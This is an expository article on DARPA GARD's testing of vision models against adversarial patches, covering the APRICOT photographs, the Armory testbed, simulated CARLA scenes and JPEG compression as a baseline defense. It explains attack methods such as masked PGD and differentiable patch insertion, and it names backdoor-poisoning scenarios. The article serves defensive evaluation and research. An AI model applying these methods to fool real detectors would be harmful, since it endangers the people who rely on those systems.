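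For targeted errors, the change in patch size accounts for all of the drop on SSD and most of it on RetinaNet. On Faster R-CNN, the rate expected from the size change alone is even lower than the rate measured in the photographs. For untargeted errors, the size change accounts for only a fifth to a third of the drop.

The groups are too broad to settle the question, because "small" covers different sizes in the two tests. Digital patches in that group filled at least 5% of the picture, while the photographed ones typically filled about 2%. This difference makes the higher targeted rate in the photographs more surprising, and size could explain more of the fall in the untargeted rate than the calculation shows.

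The medium group gives a fairer comparison because it covers the same range in both tests. It contains only 47 photographs of patches made for one of the three detectors. In about 24 of these (51%), the detector the patch was made for reported the target, compared with an expected 39% based on the digital rates for the same mix of detectors. Counting any wrong label, the rate was about 66% in the photographs, compared with an expected 73%. These photographs may come from just a few patches and photographers, so the differences in either direction could be chance. Still, they give little evidence that a printed patch loses most of its effect when it fills enough of the picture.

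The results by size show that small patches seldom produced the intended error, and most patches in the volunteers' photographs were small. This matters for judging the danger in practice, but it does not isolate the effect of ink, lighting or the camera. To do that, MITRE would have needed to insert digital copies of the same patches into the same scenes, at the same size and angle, and compare each pair of results.

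Some of the other breakdowns are based on very few photographs. The three sets together contain only 17 photographs of large patches, and the success rate of 1.0 for large Faster R-CNN patches comes from two photographs.

Only 15 photographs show a severely angled patch. Braunegg and colleagues reported that such patches did best by a large margin on the untargeted score, but that result comes mainly from nine photographs of Faster R-CNN patches, seven of which fooled Faster R-CNN. Of the five photographs of severely angled RetinaNet patches, only one fooled Faster R-CNN and none fooled SSD.

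The finding that targeted errors become rarer at extreme angles is just as uncertain. None of the nine severely angled Faster R-CNN patches produced a targeted error on that detector, but even at the 16% rate for moderately angled photographs, a set of nine would contain no targeted errors about one time in five by chance.

### Kites, doughnuts and the missing control patches

A patch's shape often influenced which wrong object detectors reported. In the digital test, they frequently reported square patches as kites and round ones as doughnuts. In the photographs, they also reported round patches as umbrellas, frisbees and sports balls, and square ones as televisions, handbags and books. Braunegg's team suggested that kite reports were common because kites and the patches share bright colours. Chen and colleagues had already noticed that detectors recognize kites easily at small sizes.

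If a detector reports a bright round card as a doughnut, the optimized pattern may not have caused the error. A card of the same shape with random colours or an ordinary picture might have had the same effect. APRICOT has no photographs of harmless cards for comparison, so researchers can't subtract the errors that any colourful card would cause. Lu's group had included this kind of control by photographing plain stop signs along with the altered ones.

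The untargeted errors give some reason to suspect that the missing control matters. In the photographs, their rates ranged from 33% to 43% on Faster R-CNN, 29% to 34% on RetinaNet and 15% to 20% on SSD, whichever detector the patch was made for. The rates depended more on the detector under test than on the one used to design the patch. This would be expected if some detectors were simply more likely than others to report an object on a bright card, although patterns that transfer well between detectors could produce a similar result.

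Targeted errors are better evidence of a real attack, because nobody would expect a detector to report a random square of colour as a suitcase. Some cases are still doubtful because parts of the patch look like its target. One patch aimed at "apple", for example, contains apple-like shapes. A round card could also resemble a clock or an apple without any optimization. Braunegg and colleagues argued that such a patch can still be adversarial if it attracts the detector more strongly than a natural object would. They cited Brown and colleagues, whose patches influenced a classifier more than a genuine example of the target did. However, Braunegg and colleagues did not test this on APRICOT with pictures of real apples or clocks.

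### Finding the patches

A defender can also try to find the patch and discard any detections there. Physical patches have to be bold to work at different distances and in different light, and Braunegg's team wanted to know whether that also makes them easy to find. They began with a supervised defense, in which the defender knows roughly how the attacker makes patches and can produce similar ones for training.

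The team pasted synthetic patches into the COCO training pictures at random positions, sizes and angles, then trained a version of Faster R-CNN to find them. MITRE had not used this version to make any of the APRICOT patches. One training set contained adversarial patches at full strength, and another contained them at varying strengths. A third contained patches of random noise, to check whether the detector was learning something specific to adversarial patterns.

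For each training set, the team trained one detector to find both patches and ordinary COCO objects, and another to find only patches. The table gives the average precision on the APRICOT test photographs, where a detection counts as correct if its IoU with the patch is at least 0.5.

| Patches used in training | Trained on patches and ordinary objects | Trained on patches only |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, full strength | 0.943 | 0.739 |
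| Adversarial, varying strength | 0.937 | 0.615 |
| Random noise | 0.936 | 0.478 |

When training also included ordinary objects, the detector trained on random noise in place of adversarial patches did almost as well as the one trained on full-strength adversarial patches. Braunegg and colleagues concluded that shape, colour and strength of texture are enough to find a patch. The detector's most confident false alarms were mostly colourful, highly textured objects, which supports that conclusion.

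But the result depends on the joint training. Among detectors trained to find only patches, those trained on noise patches scored much lower than those trained on adversarial ones, so the adversarial patterns were useful there. Learning about ordinary objects probably helps the detector rule out many colourful things that are not patches. With joint training, the gap also widens a little, to 0.686 against 0.635, when the score is averaged over stricter IoU limits up to 0.95.

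This is encouraging for defenders because a detector can find bold patches even if it has never seen the attacker's method, but it may be finding colourful cards in general. The dataset has no harmless cards, so the scores do not measure how often the detector would mistake a poster or a shop sign for an attack. Braunegg and colleagues also expected a clever attacker to avoid detection, either by optimizing against the patch detector or by making patches with colours and textures closer to those of natural scenes. APRICOT could not test either possibility, because its patches were already printed.

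The team then tried unsupervised defenses, which learn only from normal pictures. Two of these examined the detections that the same version of Faster R-CNN made on the test photographs before any training on patches. Of the 4,428 detections, 273 were fooling events. One defense measured how unusual the network's internal activations were for each detection compared with ordinary detections of the same class. The other repeatedly switched off a random half of the units in one layer and measured how much the predicted label changed. Both separated fooling events from other detections fairly well, and combining them worked only slightly better than using the second alone.

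The team's explanation is that the patches usually fooled the network without producing the target label, so the network was probably close to choosing something else. But a network can be equally unsure about an ordinary mistake or an odd-looking object, and the team acknowledged that such cases confused the results. These methods also need a detection to examine, so they cannot help against a patch that stops the network from detecting a real object.

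Another experiment used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and then reconstructs it, instead of an object detector. The team trained it on small windows of ordinary COCO photographs. It reconstructed windows containing a patch less accurately, and this error helped to locate the patches. Leaves and other finely detailed natural textures also caused large errors, which produced false alarms.

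A defense can find a patch while the detector still misidentifies other objects in the scene. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared several later defenses in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. NAPGuard was the best at locating patches, but NutNet, which was only average at locating them, did the most to prevent successful attacks. The researchers recommended judging a defense by the detector's average precision on the object under attack. APRICOT's patch-finding scores measure only whether the defense found the patch, so they cannot provide this figure.

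### Later criticisms of the dataset

The 2019 paper stated that the photographs had no labels for ordinary objects. Researchers need these labels to calculate mAP for a whole scene and to check whether a defense harms normal detection. If a bicycle in a photograph has no label, a correct detection of it counts as a mistake. MITRE's *APRICOT* website now provides the labels in separate files and recommends using them to measure performance before and after adding a defense. Liu and colleagues still listed incomplete labeling among the dataset's drawbacks in 2022.

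The patch labels were also limited, because MITRE marked each patch only with a rectangle. *Segment and Complete* (2021) introduced APRICOT-Mask, for which three annotators outlined every patch precisely. This gave researchers the exact pixels to remove and more accurate boxes. DARPA wrote in its 2021 announcement that APRICOT lets users project things in 3D, which does not fit the original dataset of flat photographs with rectangular boxes. The agency may have been thinking of D-APRICOT, a successor that used simulated scenes.

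Liu and colleagues also objected that some patches do not work against some models. This matters for testing defenses because DFOM is unreliable when an attack does little damage. In *Segment and Complete*, an undefended Faster R-CNN reported the attacker's target in only 11 of the 138 development photographs (7.97%), so even a perfect defense could correct only those 11. If accuracy means the share of photographs without a targeted error, correcting each one raises DFOM by about nine percentage points.

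Zheng and colleagues built a larger dataset, with 94 types of patch and 94,000 images. They judged APRICOT insufficient because it covered too few attacks and did not sort its patches by detector. They were right about the coverage, since all of APRICOT's 60 patches came from one method. But MITRE's annotation files record which detector each patch was made for, so researchers can sort them.

In *REAP* (2022), Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues criticized APRICOT for its size and its fixed patches. Their benchmark contains 14,651 road signs in real street photographs, with software that fits any digital patch to a sign and adjusts it for the angle and light. To choose the most realistic way to add the patches, they photographed 44 pairs of real signs with and without a printed patch and compared the printed patches with the digital ones. Existing attacks failed on most images in the benchmark,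 which broadly agrees with APRICOT's low success rates for targeted attacks, although the two datasets use different attacks and kinds of scene.

Liu and colleagues listed another drawback, that the fixed patches rule out adaptive attacks. MITRE optimized all 60 patterns against undefended detectors, so a good result shows only that a defense withstood patches designed without knowledge of it. Making new patches for every defense would have required printing them and sending people out to photograph them each time.

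## 2019–2021: Armory, software for running repeatable attack scenarios

Software can recompute an attack for every new defense without anyone printing a patch. Two Six Technologies, a company in Arlington, Virginia, built Armory to do this for GARD. Armory attacks a model, with or without a defense in place, and records the model's performance before and after the attack.

Most of the attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open-source Python library that originated at IBM. Armory's developers built every attack and defense on ART's templates, so a user can swap one attack or defense for another without rewriting the rest of the test.

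### One test from start to finish

The user describes a test in a text configuration file, which has a block of settings for each part of the test. One such file in Armory's public code, `xview_frcnn_masked_pgd_defended.json`, describes a test of an object detector on satellite images.

| Block | What it sets | In this test |
|---|---|---|
| `dataset` | The pictures or recordings | xView, satellite images with 62 classes of object |
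| `model` | The network and its weights | Faster R-CNN, trained on COCO and then on xView |
| `attack` | The method and its settings | Masked PGD |
| `defense` | The defense, if any | JPEG compression |
| `metric` | The scores to calculate | mAP |
| `scenario` | The code that runs the test, and how many samples to save | Object detection |
| `sysconfig` | The hardware, such as which graphics processors to use | The user's own machine |

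Masked PGD is projected gradient descent confined to one region of the picture, which here makes a square patch.

To start the test, the user types `armory run` and the location of the configuration file. Armory checks the file's format, then starts a Docker container, a self-contained package with fixed versions of the machine-learning libraries and of Armory itself. Inside the container, Armory loads the model and the data and scores the model on clean pictures. ART's code then computes the attacked pictures, and Armory scores the model on those too. Armory saves both sets of scores in a results file, with a copy of the configuration that includes any changes the user made on the command line.

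Armory's scoring code takes altered pictures as input. Projected gradient descent returns these directly, but ART's patch attacks return only a patch, so Armory uses an adapter to paste it into a picture.

Armory's *Scenarios* reports results for this test on 100 images. Without a defense, the detector's mean average precision was 0.284 on clean images and 0.142 on images with a 50-by-50-pixel patch. With JPEG compression as the defense, the scores were 0.232 and 0.139, so compression made the detector worse on clean images and recovered none of the performance lost to the patch.

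GARD's main scores require three such tests. The undefended test gives $N$ and $P$, the baseline defense gives $B$, and the new defense gives $M$. With a patch of 75 by 75 pixels, $N$ was 0.284, $P$ was 0.071 and $B$ was 0.094, so JPEG compression undid 11% of the damage. A defense that undid all of it would have a DIBD of about 9. With the smaller patch, $B$ is below $P$, so DIBD has no useful meaning.

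Armory can also record how much an attack changed each input and how much processor time it took, which helps with DARPA's request for an account of costs. According to Armory's *Measurement Overview*, the software scores a targeted attack twice, once against the true labels and once against the attacker's chosen labels. The two scores can disagree, for example when an attacker wants a stop sign read as a speed limit sign and the defended model reads it as a yield sign. The attack has then failed to produce the chosen label, but the model is still wrong.

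### What two teams can compare

Two teams that use the same file and the same version of the container run the same attack on the same data, with the same scoring code. The version matters because a container also reproduces mistakes. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* lists a correction to a poisoning scenario in which Armory had been giving the attack an untrained model. Scores from before the correction may have made defenses look better than they were. The version of ART also changed, from 1.13 in a release for GARD's sixth evaluation to 1.16 in the release for its eighth. The developers usually published Armory's version number with their results, and anyone comparing scores needs it.

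The evaluator still chooses the attack, and that choice can affect the score more than the defense does. The next table gives the undefended detector's mAP on xView under Masked PGD and under Robust DPatch, another patch attack from ART. The clean score was 0.284 throughout.

| Patch size in pixels | Masked PGD | Robust DPatch |
|---|---|---|
| 50 × 50 | 0.142 | 0.193 |
| 75 × 75 | 0.071 | 0.184 |
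| 100 × 100 | 0.076 | 0.173 |

The largest patch reduced the score by 73% under Masked PGD and by 39% under Robust DPatch. Under Masked PGD, it did slightly less damage than the middle-sized patch, although a larger patch gives the attacker more area to alter. Chance or an incomplete search for the best pattern could explain this.

An attack's settings also affect how well it works. By default, one patch attack in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox rotates the pattern by up to 22.5 degrees during optimization, whereas MITRE had rotated APRICOT's patches to any angle. A patch made with the default limit may fail when someone rotates it further.

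The number of inputs was also a choice, and Armory's published results used from 10 to 1,000. For a classifier that is right half the time, 100 independent inputs give a standard error of 5 percentage points, and 1,000 give 1.6. Two defenses tested on the same 100 pictures are somewhat easier to tell apart than that standard error suggests, but a gap of a few points is still weak evidence that one is better.

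Armory supplied a trained model to save GARD's defense teams time, but teams could replace it if their defense needed a different architecture. A team that used its own model might therefore start from a different score on unattacked data.

Finally, the evaluator has to adapt the attack to the defense. If the defense hides the gradient, for example, they may need a different loss or a substitute model. Armory's code includes tutorials on adaptive attacks with examples of both, but the evaluator still has to find the defense's weak point.

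### What a scenario specifies

A configuration file gives a test's settings, while a scenario describes the situation the test is meant to represent. The developers wrote the scenarios using a common template. The June 2020 entry for a classifier of overhead images is one of the most detailed.

| Part of the template | Classifier of overhead images |
|---|---|
| System | Labels scenes in real time, with a person watching passively or not at all |
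| Attacker's objective | Hide a scene, or draw attention to an uninteresting one |
| Operating environment | A digital pattern computed in advance; white-box, black-box and adaptive attacks |
| Capabilities and resources | Changes that are not obvious at a quick glance; a patch may cover up to 25% of the picture |
| Metrics | Accuracy, size of the change, computing cost of attack and defense |
| Baseline attacks | One faint pattern, or one patch, for all pictures |
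| Baseline defense | JPEG compression |

The attacker in this scenario has to use the same patch on every picture. Armory's developers wanted to imitate a physical attack, in which someone makes an object beforehand and cannot redesign it for each photograph. The patch lowered accuracy from 93% to 23%, and accuracy with JPEG compression was 21%.

The scenario limits how visible the attack can be because a person is watching. Most norm-bounded tests had no such reason for their limits. But the scenario gives no numerical limit for the faint pattern, so evaluators have to use their own judgement. Two evaluators could reasonably pick different limits and get different scores for the same defense.

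Some scenarios have more believable attackers than others. In the video scenario, the attacker made the video and alters it before distributing it. A digital test is appropriate here because the attacker can edit every pixel and tailor the attack to one recording. The overhead-image scenario is less convincing, because a faint pattern spread over a whole satellite photograph has no obvious physical equivalent. Another scenario uses radar and optical satellite images to classify areas by local climate zone, and lets the attacker alter a patch of up to 15% of either kind of image. The template has a line for the attacker's objective, but this scenario lists only evading correct classification, without explaining who would want that or how they would reach the data.

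### The fifteen published scenarios

By 2023 Armory's *Scenarios* had fifteen main entries, divided equally among three types. Evasion here means an attack on a finished model.

| Type | Entries |
|---|---|
| Digital evasion (5) | Speech recognition; speaker identification; image classification; climate zones from radar and optical images; actions in video |
| Physical or physical-like patches (5) | Object detection on xView and APRICOT; D-APRICOT; object detection in CARLA; tracking one pedestrian in CARLA; tracking several pedestrians in CARLA |
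| Poisoning (5) | Dirty-label backdoor; clean-label backdoor; Sleeper Agent; Witches' Brew; object detection |

The equal split depends partly on how the developers grouped the tests. An edition updated to January 2022 had eleven main entries, with xView and APRICOT listed separately. Five tested digital evasion, five involved patches and one tested poisoning, so most of the later growth was in tests with poisoned training data. The two evasion types also overlap. The video scenario includes an attack on the border of the frame, which is a kind of patch, but the developers classed it as digital.

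APRICOT was the only dataset with printed attack patterns. In the other patch tests, software inserted the pattern, sometimes adjusting it for perspective and lighting. The bullet holes and peace signs used as backdoor triggers were also image files.

APRICOT's patches were fixed, so the developers strongly recommended that teams use one of the three detectors MITRE had attacked, to keep the test as close to white-box as possible. The December 2020 version of Armory supported only one of them, Faster R-CNN.

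Norm-bounded tests also stayed in the suite. The January 2022 edition had separate academic entries for CIFAR-10 and MNIST, and the later list put both under image classification. In one poisoning attack, the attacker could change a brightness value by at most 16 on the scale from 0 to 255. The speech-recognition scenario similarly limited the added noise to less than one hundredth of the speech's power.

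One attack on the video classifier lowered accuracy from 92% to zero on 100 videos, even though its changes were limited to 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, about one step on the usual brightness scale. Tests with such small changes make sense where the attacker can edit a file, and they let researchers compare Armory's results with the older literature. But a defense described as "tested in Armory" may not have been tested against a patch, let alone a printed one, so readers need to know which scenario its developers used.

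### The public release in December 2021

DARPA announced the public collection on December 21, 2021. Parts of it were older. MITRE had presented APRICOT in 2019, and ART began outside GARD as a way for academics to share code. DARPA paid for further work on ART, aiming to make it a standard tool.

Two Six Technologies was responsible for Armory, IBM was a key developer of ART, and MITRE supplied datasets and scenarios. Google Research contributed a set of deliberately flawed defenses for self-study. Each represents a common idea and has a known weakness that researchers practise finding. These exercises address the tendency of many evaluators to stop attacking too early, which no testbed can correct alone. DARPA also credited the University of Chicago but did not specify its part.

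Bruce Draper, who managed GARD at the time, gave further reasons for openness in an interview, Open Source Initiative's *How to secure AI systems*. He argued that protecting military systems alone would not be enough, because an enemy could paralyse a city by making privately owned self-driving cars crash. Software also crosses borders, and a safe American component is of little use if connected to an unsafe foreign one. Draper wanted defenses in wide use before large-scale attacks began. He did not expect any defense to last forever, but if developers all used ART, they could quickly adopt a replacement.

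According to Draper, ART was for developers, who could use it to attack and strengthen their own systems. Armory was for the separate staff who test systems, including those bought from outside, before an organization relies on them.

Publishing the tools also gave them to attackers. This probably added little danger, because GARD worked with attacks that researchers had already published. A bigger problem is that once test data is public, later teams can tune their defenses to it, which makes the tests less useful for judging those defenses. The developers partly allowed for this by releasing separate development and test data. For the sixth evaluation, they released the test data for two CARLA scenarios after the development data.

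### Armory-library, the replacement

The old testbed's last major release came out in October 2023 for GARD's eighth evaluation, followed by two small corrections. According to the notice reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, its developers renamed it GARD-Armory and reserved it for teams in the program. They directed everyone else to a new package, armory-library, which Two Six Technologies developed under contracts with DARPA and the US Army.

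With the new package, the user writes a short Python program instead of a configuration file, and defines each test as a "chain" of dataset, changes to the inputs, model and metrics. One chain might use clean pictures and another attacked ones. Tests don't need a container, and models can come from public collections such as Hugging Face. This suits an engineer who wants to test an existing model. It is less suited to a standard test for many teams, because users have to keep the software versions consistent themselves and a program can vary in more ways than a configuration file. The library logs its settings and scores, so a careful team can still document what it did.

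It also covers less. According to Armory's *Getting Started*, the library supports image classification and object detection, which leaves out sound, video and tracking. Its developers planned to add poisoning attacks later. At least ten of the fifteen GARD scenarios are therefore unsupported. The tutorial looks unfinished, with question marks where it should explain why a dataset needs an adapter.

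Development had slowed by early 2026. In March, Ecosyste.ms' *armory-library*, a page of statistics on the software, dated the last change to about eight months earlier. The page also counted 73 changes by three people over a year, so the library was not abandoned when that count was taken. It had few users, with 61 downloads in a month from the main Python package index. The package it replaced had 227 in a month at about the same time, although its developers had stopped maintaining it. Both figures include some automated downloads. Researchers who want to rerun GARD's sound, video, tracking or poisoning scenarios still need the older, unmaintained testbed.

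## 2021–2023: patches inserted into simulated scenes

Nobody could easily re-optimize APRICOT's printed patterns against a new defense, so GARD's evaluators began using green-screen insertion in 2021. Each scene contains a blank green panel, which software replaces with the pattern the attack has computed for the defense being tested. The street, lighting and camera position stay the same for every defense.

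The method is quick and repeatable, but its results may not apply to printed patches if the inserted patterns don't closely resemble photographed ones.

### Three ways to insert a patch

The crudest method is to paste the pattern's pixels into a finished picture. In an example by Liu and colleagues at Intel and MITRE, a pasted patch stands on shaded pavement, but no shadow falls on the patch.

D-APRICOT (Dynamic APRICOT), the successor to MITRE's photograph collection, uses the green panel to measure the light. Its makers knew the panel's true colour, so they could work out from the picture how the scene had altered it. Software then applies the same alteration to the attack pattern, fits the pattern to the panel and inserts the result. In symbols, the finished picture is

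$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot c(h(p))$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $p$ is the flat pattern, $h$ fits it to the panel's perspective and $c$ corrects its colour. The mask $m$ is 1 where the panel is visible and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. If shade reduces the panel to 40% of its normal brightness, $c$ changes a pattern value of 200 to 80. Simple pasting leaves out $c$ and often $h$.

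The most elaborate method uses the driving simulator CARLA. The user places a panel in the simulated street and applies the pattern as its texture, the image a simulator wraps over an object's surface. CARLA draws the panel with the rest of the scene, so the panel receives the same shadows, lighting and reflections as its surroundings. CARLA can also replace a texture while the simulation is running.

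Liu and colleagues divided the path from a scene to a model's answer into four stages and identified where each kind of attack enters. Pasted pixels enter at the last stage, recognition, after the camera has taken the picture. D-APRICOT's patches enter earlier, at preprocessing. Printed patches and CARLA textures enter at the start, in the scene itself, although in CARLA both the scene and the camera are simulated.

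An attack added late in the process of producing an image avoids obstacles that a real attacker would face. Liu's team found D-APRICOT's patches more realistic than pasted ones but could still see artifacts in them. The method also works only on flat panels and cannot cover a three-dimensional object. In the CARLA simulator, the team wrapped a ShapeShifter pattern around a Tesla Model 3, and the detector detected an orange. Testing this on a real street would have required painting a car, possibly several times.

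They compared the three methods using only example pictures, without success rates, and left a large study for later. The pictures are good evidence that a rendered patch looks more natural to a person, but they don't measure how much the difference matters to a detector.

### D-APRICOT

Armory's developers describe D-APRICOT as 15 scenes, each shown in every combination of three panel shapes, three distances, three camera heights and three camera angles, for a total of 1,215 images. The panels are diamonds, rectangles and octagons, all shapes used for American road signs. Armory's *Adversarial Datasets* divides the images into groups of three, with 81 groups for development and 324 for testing. Each group shows the same panel from three angles. The attacker wants the detector to report a chosen object where the panel stands.

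D-APRICOT's scenes are most likely simulated, though the evidence conflicts. Liu and colleagues wrote that the dataset used CARLA with customized assets, and two members of their team, Colin Busho and Mike Tan, had worked on D-APRICOT and so were in the best position to know. The 2021 paper that introduced it, by Threet, Busho and colleagues, is called *Physical Adversarial Attacks in Simulated Environments*. However, Armory's developers wrote of "natural lighting metadata", and the images have the upright 4:3 shape of a phone photograph. The images also lack labels for background objects such as cars, which a simulator could have supplied automatically.

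In tests of 100 examples, Armory's developers recorded a success rate of 99% for Masked PGD and 56% for Robust DPatch in simulated scenes. APRICOT's printed patches had made their intended detector report the target in only about 9% of photographs. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of printing, because an evaluator can optimize a simulated patch for the scene in which it will appear, while MITRE's volunteers took finished patches wherever they liked.

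Panel size made little difference. Robust DPatch succeeded on 51% of small panels, 61% of medium ones and 55% of large ones. With 100 examples in each group, chance could produce gaps of this size.

### The simulated streets

GARD's later evaluations used several sets of CARLA scenes. Some sets have street-level or overhead pictures for testing detectors, and others have videos for testing trackers, which have to follow people through the scene. All the sets contain green panels.

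| Set | Development data | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Street-level detection | 31 images | 20 images in the published results |
| Overhead detection | 20 images | 15 images |
| Tracking one pedestrian | 20 videos | 20 videos |
| Tracking several pedestrians | 20 videos | Results added later |

The test sets are small. Armory's dataset list gives 30 street-level test images, but the published results cover only 20. Each image may contain many objects to detect, so 20 images provide more evidence than 20 yes-or-no trials. But objects in the same image share its light, viewpoint and patch, so the results for those objects aren't independent.

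Intel and MITRE built a tool on top of CARLA for collecting data of this kind. The user writes a configuration file that sets the weather, the time of day, the paths of vehicles and pedestrians, and the position of each sensor. The sensors include colour and depth cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A sensor can stay still, ride on a vehicle, move in a straight line, rotate or shake. The tool saves the sensor data and labels every object automatically, whereas APRICOT's makers had to label theirs by hand. The automatic labels include each object's exact outline.

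In one published example, two pedestrians walk past each other while three fixed sensors record 300 frames. The file also sets a random seed, a starting number that makes the simulation produce the same events each time. By keeping the seed unchanged, a researcher can repeat the scene in sun, rain or fog, which isn't possible on a real street, and attribute any change in the model's performance to the weather. Liu and colleagues used the same control over the scene to test a defense that failed once the simulated camera moved.

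More data can also help the attacker. In one example from Liu's team, a child walks past a wall with a patch on it. A patch optimized on a single video worked poorly on other walkers, one optimized on five videos did better, and one optimized on ten did best. The team gave no success rates for this either. The example still illustrates a risk in GARD's small datasets, because a patch can suit one recording but be of little use to an attacker who has to leave it on a wall.

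The team hoped that researchers would share datasets as configuration files that anyone could use to rebuild the scenes with new textures. But Xu, Szyller and colleagues found in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) that GARD's own released object-detection dataset lacked essential CARLA metadata, so they had to recreate every scene.

They also pointed out that GARD's official tests were limited to patches that software had inserted into finished CARLA images, so the simulator drew the streets but not the attack patterns. In terms of Liu's four stages, the tests were closer to D-APRICOT than to the full rendering that the new tool made possible.

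### Why one patch attack was much stronger

Armory's developers ran two patch attacks on the object detectors, called Robust DPatch and Adversarial Patch. The table gives the undefended detectors' mAP from Armory's baseline results, with a dash where the developers published no score.

| Scenes | Sensors | No attack | Robust DPatch | Adversarial Patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, development | Colour | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
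| Street, test | Colour | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| Street, development | Colour and depth | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Street, test | Colour and depth | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Overhead, development | Colour | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0.05 |
| Overhead, test | Colour | 0.60 | – | 0.04 |
| Overhead, development | Colour and depth | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Overhead, test | Colour and depth | 0.58 | – | 0.19 |

On the street-level test images, Robust DPatch lowered the colour detector's score by 0.07 and Adversarial Patch by 0.41. On the overhead development images, Adversarial Patch lowered the score almost to zero.

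The main technical difference is in the insertion step. To improve a pattern, an attack needs to know how each value in it affects the loss. By the chain rule of calculus, this has two parts:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = \left(\frac{\partial x'}{\partial p}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial L}{\partial x'}$$

The factor on the right describes how each pixel of the finished picture affects the detector's loss, and any white-box attack can get it from the detector. The factor in brackets describes how each value in the flat pattern affects the finished picture after the software has shrunk, slanted and shaded it. Armory's version of Adversarial Patch uses a differentiable insertion step, so the attack can calculate both factors. The insertion step in its version of Robust DPatch is not differentiable, so that attack must work without the exact value of the factor in brackets.

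If the pattern is 400 values wide but the panel is only 40 pixels wide in the picture, each visible pixel blends roughly 100 pattern values. An attack that uses the full gradient can change each value by the right amount. Without the full gradient, it may change the wrong values, or change neighbouring values in opposite directions so that the changes cancel out when blended.

Robust DPatch had the weaker result even though the developers gave it 2,000 steps and Adversarial Patch only 1,000. They also found it considerably slower in the tracking tests. The two methods may differ in ways other than the gradient, so this comparison alone can't show how much of the gap comes from the gradient. Whatever the cause, a defense tested only against Robust DPatch on these images would have faced an attack that does little damage.

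### False objects

The street-level test panels fill at most 1% of the picture, less than the 2% typical of APRICOT's patches. Under the Adversarial Patch attack, they still badly disrupted detection, mostly by making the detector report objects that were not there. On the street-level test images, the average number of false objects per picture rose from 4 to 43, and the share of real objects the detector missed rose from 16% to 40%. On the overhead development images, false objects rose from 3 to 56 per picture, and the share of real objects missed rose from 29% to 80%.

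The false objects help explain why the overhead mAP fell as low as 0.05 when the detector was still finding 19% of the real objects. The score depends on how the detections rank by confidence. If a detector finds all ten cars in a picture but gives fifty false cars higher confidence, precision is zero for the first fifty detections and never rises above 10 in 60, so average precision is at most about 0.17.

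Whether that is as bad as the score implies depends on how the detector is used. Many false detections of people would be a serious failure in a car that brakes when it detects a person, while the disappearance rate matters more to an analyst who must not miss a vehicle. Armory reports these errors separately, and they are more informative here than mAP alone.

### Adding a depth camera

A depth camera records the distance to each point in the scene. It might help against a printed pattern, because ink on a flat panel changes the panel's colours but not its distance. On the street-level test images without an attack, the detector using both colour and depth scored 0.90, compared with 0.79 for colour alone.

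Adding depth data did little to limit the damage. The Adversarial Patch attack lowered the colour detector's score by 0.41 and the combined detector's by 0.40. Depth helped slightly more on the overhead development images, where the score fell by 0.52 with it and 0.60 without it.

These tests gave the attacker control over both sensors. On the street-level images and the overhead development images, the attack could change the recorded depth by up to 3 metres. An attacker could not do this with a sheet of paper and would need a large solid object or some way to interfere with the sensor. The scenario includes no explanation of how they would do this.

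The developers set a far tighter depth limit of 3 centimetres for the overhead test images, and the attack still lowered the score from 0.58 to 0.19. This suggests that the attack did not need large changes in depth and that the detector was easy to mislead through colour. But the 20 development images and 15 test images showed different scenes. A fair check would test both limits on the same images, along with an attack that changes only colour.

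### Tracking people past a patch

In the tracking tests, the attacker has to use one pattern for a whole video, as someone who had put up a poster would. The pattern's position and angle in the picture can change from frame to frame if the camera moves.

Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* covers a tracker that follows a single pedestrian. On the 20 test videos, the attack reduced the mean intersection over union (IoU) of the tracker's box and the pedestrian's true box from 0.52 to 0.15, so the two boxes usually overlapped little.

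Tracking several people is harder to score because a tracker can find everyone but confuse who is who. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* therefore scores detection and association separately, where association means matching each person to the same track over time. The overall score, HOTA, is the geometric mean of the two, averaged over several thresholds for how closely the predicted boxes must match the true ones.

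| Attack on the undefended tracker | Detection | Association | HOTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Robust DPatch | 0.39 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Adversarial Patch | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Adversarial Patch reduced the detection score by 63% and the association score by only 8%. The patch mainly disrupted the tracker's detector, while the step that links detections over time still worked reasonably well on the remaining detections. A defense for this tracker would probably work best by protecting the detector.

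Programmers at poloclub, a research group at Georgia Tech, noticed that in some of these videos the recorded corners of the green panel drift relative to the simulated world. A pattern fitted to those corners would slide along a wall from frame to frame, unlike a real poster. They published a program that uses the corners from one accurate frame to calculate their positions in the others.

### JPEG compression as the baseline defense

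The standard baseline defense for these tests was to compress images and multi-pedestrian videos with JPEG, and single-pedestrian videos with a video format. Compression takes little computation and needs no training. The next table applies DFOM, the share of the attack's damage that a defense undoes, to Armory's results. The scores are mAP for detection, IoU for tracking one pedestrian and HOTA for tracking several.

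| Test | Attack | No attack, undefended | No attack, compressed | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, compressed | DFOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street test, colour | Robust DPatch | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.64 | −1.14 |
| Street test, colour and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Street test, colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.18 |
| Overhead development, colour | Robust DPatch | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.40 | −0.14 |
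| Overhead development, colour and depth | Robust DPatch | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Overhead development, colour and depth | Adversarial Patch | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| One pedestrian, test | Patch | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Several pedestrians, development | Robust DPatch | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.34 | −2.00 |

Compression recovered less than a fifth of the loss under the stronger attack for the street-level detector that used colour and depth. It passed GARD's first-phase minimum of 0.3 in only one row, against the weaker attack.

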